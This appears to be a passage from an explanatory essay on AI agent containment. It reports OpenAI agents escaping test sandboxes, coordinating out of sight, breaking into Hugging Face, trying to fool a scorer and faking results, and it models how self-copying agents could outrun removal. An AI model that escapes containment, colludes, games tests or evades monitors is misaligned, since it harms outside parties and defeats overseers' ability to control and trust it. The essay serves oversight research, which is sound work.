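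Even if an agent's behaviour in a simulated town closely matched its behaviour outside, researchers could confirm this only for harms small enough for people to undo, since nobody should test an agent on a real power grid. They would have to judge from minor thefts and lies whether an agent would do something much worse. They could partly check that judgement by raising the stakes in steps, from a few dollars to a few thousand, and seeing whether the gap between simulated and real behaviour stayed the same.

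## Whether agents stay inside their test environments

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke out of their sandboxes and attacked a real company without being told to. But people let agents out on purpose far more often than agents break out.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant each to work alone, without internet access. It left off some of the safeguards it puts on released products because it wanted to see what the models could do.

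Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

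Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score without the attack by submitting the flags.

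Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One described it in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI reports that a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

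The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. They used a sandbox belonging to a customer of the cloud computing company Modal as a base for the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* adds that the agents compromised login details on four other platforms. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

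OpenAI credits Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July. The Record reports that the company went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the main attack began. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related system failure in early July didn't know how significant that behavior was.

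### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI, answering seven questions agreed in advance. Nearly all the records they read dated from 7 to 13 July, so they did not study the earlier episodes in training or most of the break-in at OpenAI itself. They also did not examine how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

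Wijk and colleagues could not experiment on the unreleased model that ran about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran the other 5% of the attacking agents. The researchers caught several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

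The main events are well established, since Hugging Face also analysed the attack from its own records. The account of the agents' motives is less certain because it depends on reasoning the agents wrote down, much of which another AI system selected and summarised.

### Which conditions for harm the incident met

| Condition | Did the incident meet it? |
|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour arises | Yes. Agents attacked companies that had no part in the test |
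| The behaviour survives testing | It didn't have to, because the damage happened during a test. OpenAI did miss early warnings |
| The agent gains effects outside its simulation | Yes. Agents reached the internet and other companies' computers |
| The damage outruns human correction | Mostly no. Hugging Face shut the agents out within about two days of the main attack, though nobody can undo the copying of private data |

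People may have been lucky with the last condition. Early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face shut the agents out, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that did most to coordinate the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect some outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. If these agents had kept running, Hugging Face would have faced a larger and better organised attack.

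### How the three positions fare

The incident is a poor test of Hendrycks's prediction that evolution will make agents selfish, because no agent reproduced. OpenAI uses "ecosystem" to mean a group of agents that divided up work and traded favours, while Müller and colleagues use it to mean a population that evolves without human control.

However, training did select for some of the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and test code, a behaviour that training then reinforced. Boudry and Friederich think most breeders have no reason to reward selfishness. OpenAI had no reason to reward break-ins either, but it rewarded agents for completing tasks, including some that had cheated.

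Omohundro's argument fits how OpenAI's agents treated resources better than how they treated their own survival. Like his chess robot, they broke into other machines to do better at a game, in their case a test, and some began collecting access and passwords just because these might be useful to the group. But they weren't protective of their own existence. Several volunteered for experiments that could crash their own run or make them fail their task, so that the others could learn about the scorer. When Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, some decided to wait for access to return.

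That makes it hard to see the agents as struggling to stay alive, though it doesn't refute the argument about survival, since an agent that wants the group to succeed may have good reason to sacrifice itself. The agents also spent days on a check that didn't exist, which was a strange way to pursue their goal. They resemble Bostrom's patient schemer less than the agents Taylor worries about, which are skilled at hacking but bad at judging whether it serves any purpose.

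The agents were pursuing a score, which supports Boudry's view that an AI system's goals are narrow targets set by people. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that Anthropic similarly found no evidence that its own models were pursuing goals of their own in three incidents. But Hugging Face still lost control of its servers. A chess engine also has a narrow goal, and it is safe partly because it can only choose moves. Agents that can write software and search for security flaws have many more ways to pursue a narrow goal, including some that harm other people.

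### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the model responsible, paused some training and began building more isolated sandboxes. It now requires software to monitor the written reasoning, during training and testing, of any agent that can use tools and runs on a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the software raises a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also changing what it rewards so that agents learn to report a broken task or stop working on it, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

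The first round of changes did not stop a research model from gaining limited internet access, after which OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced training run of this kind before continuing it. In October the company cut off internet access during the training of its most advanced models (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). By November it had a central system that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

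OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they should do well on it. The monitors also rely on the agents' written reasoning. In July the agents tried to disguise their actions from the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contain commands whose results they had faked, but they showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. Agents that did would be harder to monitor.

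Isolation also gets harder as the number of agents grows. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would find a way out of a sandbox. If a developer runs 20,000 agents independently, the chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. If that agent can tell the others how, the sandbox has failed for all of them. Developers therefore have good reason to monitor what agents do as well as strengthen the sandbox. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

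Sometimes an agent can get out of its test environment because of a human mistake. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system during testing. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) says the model could reach the internet because an outside testing company had set up the test wrongly.

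### Artificial life in the open world

Other researchers deliberately give agents access to the outside world. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) points out that artificial life has mostly existed in closed worlds with rules written by its designers, so nobody knew whether an agent built to maintain itself could cope in the real world. The researchers gave six language-model agents internet access, long-term memories and a budget, and let them run for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. Each thought cost money, and an agent that ran out of money would be operationally dead.

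The agents ran on personal-assistant software that included an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power. Masumori and colleagues removed that instruction and told the agents that they were artificial life. Activity that no message had prompted then rose steeply. The researchers made several changes during the project, so they can't say how much this one contributed to the rise.

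Each agent started with $600, but none earned enough to support itself, and the researchers eventually gave them a basic income of $15 a day. After 85 days, an agent called sami made the project's first sale, a $5 book of its own essays. The agents also wrote music, built websites and devised a plan for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere if its computer failed.

Masumori and colleagues report no attempts to seize resources or escape containment. The closest call began with an unsolicited email from outside, which gave an agent called liv an access key for an online service. Liv ran a command with the key before checking who had sent it. Nothing serious followed, and the agents began recording how much they trusted each contact.

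The researchers say that people control the agents' resources, watch what they do and can halt any of them. They are cautious about publishing the full code because others could misuse it. They expect to learn whether an agent can look after itself without coming into conflict with people. They suggest that an agent may have reason to cooperate if it depends on other people's money, platforms and trust, but they accept that their results are "no safety guarantee".

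OpenAI's agents in ExploitGym were pursuing a test score and broke into several companies, while OpenLife's agents, whose purpose was to survive, did almost no harm. Omohundro's argument might lead one to expect the reverse. The comparison isn't fair, because OpenAI ran far more agents, on models with fewer safeguards, and had asked them to hack. But it does suggest that an agent's abilities and its assigned task can matter more than whether its goal is to survive. Masumori and colleagues noticed that their agents' models were much better at solving problems they were given than at finding and solving the ones that threatened their survival.

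### Personal agents with email and money

Most agents that act in the real world do so because a customer wants them to. Companies now offer personal agents that read and send email and buy things through accounts the customer connects. Customers like them because they can finish a chore instead of explaining how to do it. These agents don't have to escape a test environment, because their owners have already given them passwords and payment cards.

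OpenAI says its released products have protections that were missing in July, including standing instructions, filters for dangerous requests and a second system that reviews risky actions. In its tests on ExploitGym, adding the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise computer systems. This is good evidence that safeguards can prevent hacking, but weaker evidence that they can prevent harm during ordinary errands, where an agent may cause harm by trusting an email it shouldn't, as liv did.

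Every day, a personal agent reads messages from strangers, some of whom are thieves. Its owner could review every payment before approving it, but would lose much of the convenience. After approving two hundred sensible purchases, the owner may also stop reading the requests, as Hendrycks expects companies to do.

### Measuring whether containment is improving

By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from sandboxes or faking results. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. A count alone can't show whether containment is improving, because agents do more work every year.

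Developers could instead publish the number of incidents per million hours of agent work. Suppose there are 4 incidents in a million hours one year and 20 in 50 million hours the next. The rate has fallen tenfold, from 4 per million hours to 0.4, but there are five times as many incidents. For the total to fall, the rate has to drop faster than the hours grow. It also takes many hours without an incident to show that the rate is low. A developer that sees no incidents in a million hours can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three per million hours.

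Better monitoring would raise the recorded rate, because developers would catch incidents they used to miss. They could allow for this by staging escapes and seeing how many their monitors detect. If the monitors catch eight out of ten, 20 recorded incidents imply about 25 real ones, or more if real escapes are harder to detect than staged ones.

Incidents that affect outsiders should have their own rate, because a combined rate could hide a few serious break-ins among thousands of minor violations. It would also help to know how long each incident lasted and who noticed it first. Hugging Face stopped the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Containment is improving if developers start catching their agents within minutes, before anyone outside is affected, but it is failing if victims are still the first to find out, even if the published rate is low.

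Companies have a reason to undercount incidents, so METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants those researchers to have access to run the models involved, so they can test whether an agent that broke into a company for a test score would do something worse for a larger reward.

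## Whether self-copying agents could outrun attempts to remove them

Hugging Face ended the July attack by shutting OpenAI's agents out of its servers. If those agents had left working copies of themselves on computers across the internet, shutting them out of one company would have removed only a few. To remove the rest, people would have had to find and delete copies faster than the agents could make new ones.

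### R, the number of copies each copy makes

Epidemiologists make the same comparison for diseases using R0. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to how epidemics grow, defines R0 as the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. For agents, R here means the average number of new copies each copy makes before someone removes it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts a new agent only if it is running and can help add more, so a stolen model file that nobody runs does not add to R.

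Suppose R is 0.8. An agent that gets loose, by accident or because someone releases it, makes 0.8 copies on average. Those make 0.64 more, and so on:

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

Each release therefore produces five agents in all, counting the original, before the line dies out. If ten agents get loose in every generation, about 50 will be running at any time, and that number will hold steady. Cutting releases to one per generation would reduce it to about five, so a ban on releasing self-replicating agents would help even if some people broke it.

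A small difference in how fast people respond could determine whether the number of agents grows or shrinks. If an agent copies itself once every ten days and people take eight days on average to remove it, it makes an average of 0.8 copies before removal (R = 0.8), and the number of agents shrinks. If people take eleven days, R is 1.1, and a hundred copies become about 11,700 in 50 generations (100 × 1.1^50).

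How fast the copies spread depends on both R and the length of a generation. When R is 1.1, their number doubles about every seven generations, which takes about a day if a generation lasts three and a half hours and about a year if it lasts seven weeks.

R also depends on the surroundings. *Microbial Primer* gives measles an R0 of 12 to 18, depending on the population. An agent's R falls when computer owners fix the weakness that lets copies in. If R starts at 1.1, protecting a tenth of the vulnerable computers lowers it to 0.99, and the outbreak starts to shrink. Owners would have to protect more than 93% of those computers for the outbreak to shrink if R started at 15.

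### How an outbreak that is dying out can evolve

A low R is less reassuring if copies can change. *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (Antia, Regoes and colleagues, 2003) models how an animal disease that spreads poorly among people could still cause an epidemic. Each person who catches the disease from an animal starts a chain of infections that would normally die out, but each new infection has a small chance of being a mutant with an R above 1. The closer the original strain's R is to 1, the longer the chains last and the more chances there are for such a mutant to appear.

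The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose one new copy in 1,000 is a variant with an R of 1.1. At an R of 0.8, each release leads to four new copies on average, so a thousand releases lead to about 4,000 new copies and about four variants.

Most of these variants will still disappear, because a variant that makes 1.1 copies on average will often make none. Its line dies out only if the lines of all its copies do. If the number of copies varies randomly in the way Antia and colleagues assume for infections, the chance of dying out, q, satisfies:

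q = e^(1.1 × (q − 1)), which gives q ≈ 0.82

A single variant therefore has about an 18% chance of starting a lasting outbreak. With four variants expected, the chance that at least one succeeds is about half. The table shows how this changes with the original R.

| Original R | New copies from 1,000 releases | Expected variants | Chance that at least one takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1 | 16% |
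| 0.8 | 4,000 | 4 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 9 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 19,000 | 19 | 96% |

This makes it risky to hold R just below 1. *Epidemic spreading under mutually independent intra- and inter-host pathogen evolution* (2021) points out that governments are tempted to do so because stricter measures disrupt society more. Companies could be tempted too if finding and removing the last few copies of an agent cost more than the damage those copies did.

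This kind of evolution is a known problem with the oral polio vaccine, which contains a live virus. *A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution* explains that the vaccine virus is designed to have an R0 below 1 but can evolve to spread more easily.

The danger drops sharply if a variant needs several changes. Suppose it needs two, each with a one in 1,000 chance of arising in any copy, and the first does nothing by itself. A thousand releases at an R of 0.8 produce about four copies with the first change. Those four lead to about 16 more copies, so the expected number with both changes is 0.016, or about one for every 62,000 releases.

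Nobody knows how many changes an AI agent would need to evade removal. In Hintze's tiny self-replicating models, every copying error in working code broke the program, which suggests that random errors would seldom help. But an agent that rewrites its own tools can make several useful changes at once. Attempts to delete the copies would also favour any that were hard to delete.

### When a larger group spreads better

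So far, R has not depended on the number of copies. Crawley and Tanaka consider what happens if agents work together and larger groups are better at taking over computers. Animals also sometimes benefit from numbers. In 1932, the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

In Crawley and Tanaka's model, the agents make one joint attempt in each period to gain the means to add more agents. The population then changes by:

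N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

N is the number of agents, and p(N) is the chance that their joint attempt succeeds. κ is the number of new agents per existing agent when the attempt succeeds, and μ is the share of agents lost each period, for example because people shut them down or they run out of computing time.

Suppose 20% of the agents disappear each week, and a success adds one new agent for every two existing ones. The group holds steady if it succeeds 40% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If ten agents succeed only 30% of the time, they shrink by 5% a week on average. If a hundred agents succeed 50% of the time, they grow by 5% a week. The larger group grows even though its agents are no more capable than those in the smaller one.

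Ten such agents would die out in a safety test. That result would be accurate but misleading, because someone could push the population over the threshold just by running more agents at once, as developers increasingly do. In July, OpenAI's agents already shared discoveries and divided up work.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't offer it as a forecast. They assume people remove the same share of a large group as of a small one, and the agents never run short of computers to take over. But a large group may be easier to notice, and if people removed 30% of the hundred agents each week instead of 20%, that group would shrink too.

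### What tests have found and left out

In tests in 2025 and 2026, researchers found that some AI models can copy themselves to other computers without human help, at least when told to and given a simplified task. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the success rate on its own tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Müller and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that some systems have done so without explicit prompting.

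R depends partly on how long each copy lasts when people are looking for it, which a test's success rate doesn't include. In October 2026, Anthropic suggested that small models might, within months, be able to spread without a data centre. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the models to spread and left the target computers unprotected (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

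Copies also need computing power. The largest models run only in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and switch them off. Small models are harder to control because anyone can download them, but they are less capable.

Money also limits agents that have to cover their own costs. The six agents in the OpenLife project couldn't earn enough to do so, and an agent that copies itself has two sets of costs. An agent could avoid this problem by stealing computing time, but the computer's owner may notice.

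Kurtzer was criticising Zhou and Freeman's post *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to grow slowly, perhaps doubling every few days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two months. People would have weeks to respond, but only if they noticed the outbreak while it was small.

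### The case for a lasting arms race

Boudry accepts that feral AI would probably be very hard to eradicate. He notes that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. But he denies that failing to eradicate feral AI would end the world, and his main evidence is the history of computer viruses.

People have been fighting computer viruses since the 1980s. A hacker with a new virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it, and some viruses change their own code to delay recognition. The defenders then update their software, long before the virus has reached every computer. Neither side has won, and Boudry sees no truly catastrophic outcome in that time.

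He also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. As hosts become scarce, a parasite has more trouble reaching a new one, so its R usually falls below 1 before the last host dies. The same thing happened in Tierra, where parasites crowded out the programs they depended on and then died off. Feral agents would depend on people to keep the electricity on and replace broken computers. If they did enough damage to stop people from doing this, their own numbers would fall.

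Boudry thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only through a very fast takeoff, in which an agent with a slight advantage improves itself so quickly that it wins permanently before anyone can respond. He finds this very implausible because no other kind of evolution works that way.

### Where these comparisons may break down

One weakness in the comparison is speed. Hosts and parasites usually evolve together over many generations, which gives the hosts time to develop defences. An agent could change its methods within hours, while a software company may need weeks to fix a flaw and its customers may take longer to install the fix. Müller and colleagues also warn that self-accelerating feedback makes the timing of the threat hard to predict. Crawley and Tanaka's model shows how this could happen: small groups die out again and again until one is large enough to grow.

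Agents can also learn, unlike an ordinary computer virus, which can do only what its programmer built into it. Zhou and Freeman expect a self-copying AI to be able to work out how to use unfamiliar devices. Nolan reports that small models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies. On one part of the task, the first generation succeeded 45% of the time, and the best later generation succeeded 84% of the time.

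Learning of this kind could raise R without any lucky variants. If ten agents escape with an R of 0.8, and the notes they pass on raise R by 5% in each generation, R reaches 1.02 by the fifth generation. About five copies would be running by then, and their number would tend to grow, though they might still die out by chance. But defenders can learn too, and they could read the notes of any copy they captured.

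Boudry mentions an exception to his point about parasites and predators, which is that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction towards the end of the last ice age. He replies that humans were a uniquely intelligent species competing with large, dumb animals, whereas feral AI would have to compete with tame AI.

The defenders would probably have the better AI, at least at first. AISI cites estimates that freely available models are four to eight months behind the best private ones. That lead helps only if defenders can use the better models to protect ordinary people's computers, and it would disappear if one of the best models escaped.

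Unlike parasites, the ice age hunters could also eat something else when one kind of prey ran out. An agent that needs people to run power stations and chip factories is more like a parasite. If machines took over that work, agents could survive without people, and the comparison with parasites would no longer be reassuring.

A catastrophe can also fall far short of extinction. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century without coming close to wiping out humanity. If a swarm of agents took over internet infrastructure, that would be a disaster even if everyone survived. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that agents could do this using networks of hijacked computers, according to Crawley and Tanaka.

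### When a nuisance becomes a catastrophe

AISI describes possible outcomes ranging from "a minor annoyance", such as a persistent spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a much worse one, in which the copies best at avoiding detection, making money and resisting interference replace the rest, and people permanently lose control.

The harm would depend on both the number of copies and what each one can access. If each copy costs its victims $1,000 a week, the 50 copies in the first example would do $2.6 million of damage a year, which is small on a global scale. A million copies would do $52 billion a year, and within two years they would pass the $100 billion that the Delphi study counted as catastrophic. But one copy with access to a power company's controls might do more harm than thousands on household devices. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks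 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes research from 2025 which found that an agent's goals, persistence and access to tools matter far more than whether it can make another copy.

Agents like today's seem more likely to be a nuisance, with occasional expensive outbreaks, than a catastrophe, because they depend on other people's computers and the best defenders have stronger models. A catastrophe would probably require copies that kept multiplying for months despite a determined effort to remove them, or that reached a vital system before anyone noticed. Past computer viruses couldn't learn or plan, so their history doesn't rule this out.

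### What researchers would need to measure

The most useful measurement would be R itself while defenders are trying to remove the agents. Researchers could release agents in a sealed network where computing power is limited and costs money, then count how many working copies each copy makes before a security team finds and deletes it.

Showing that R is below 1 would take a large test. If researchers followed 100 copies and measured an R of 0.95, the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.76 to 1.14. They would have to get the same result from nearly 1,500 copies to be reasonably confident that the true value was below 1.

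Developers would also need to test groups of different sizes. Crawley and Tanaka propose gradually adding agents in a controlled environment, measuring how their ability grows, and estimating the group size at which they would take off. Developers would have to repeat this for each new generation of models, since more capable agents may take off in smaller groups.

To see whether learning or evolution raises R, researchers could test the first and tenth generations against the same defenders. If R had risen, they could restore the original notes and tools one at a time to find out which changes mattered, and whether one was enough or several had to occur together.

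Such tests are themselves risky, because agents have broken out of sandboxes before. Rana and Singh want developers to give every version of an agent a revocable digital signature. Researchers could build their test agents to stop working without a valid signature, though the agents might find a way to remove that requirement.

Outside the laboratory, the size of small outbreaks would give an early warning. When R is below 1, outbreaks average 1 / (1 − R) copies, counting the original. If the average rose from 1.25 copies to ten over a few years, R would have risen from 0.2 to 0.9, and people would know that agents were getting close to sustained spread even though every outbreak so far had died out. Antia and colleagues suggested a similar approach for diseases, in which people who are often exposed to infected animals are tested to see whether infections usually stop with them.

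Investigators would miss many of the smallest outbreaks, which would make the average outbreak look larger than it was. They would also need to record which copy came from which, or they might mistake ten separate escapes for one outbreak of ten. They would need to record what each copy had access to and what damage it did, since an outbreak of three copies inside a hospital's network could matter more than one of 3,000 on televisions.
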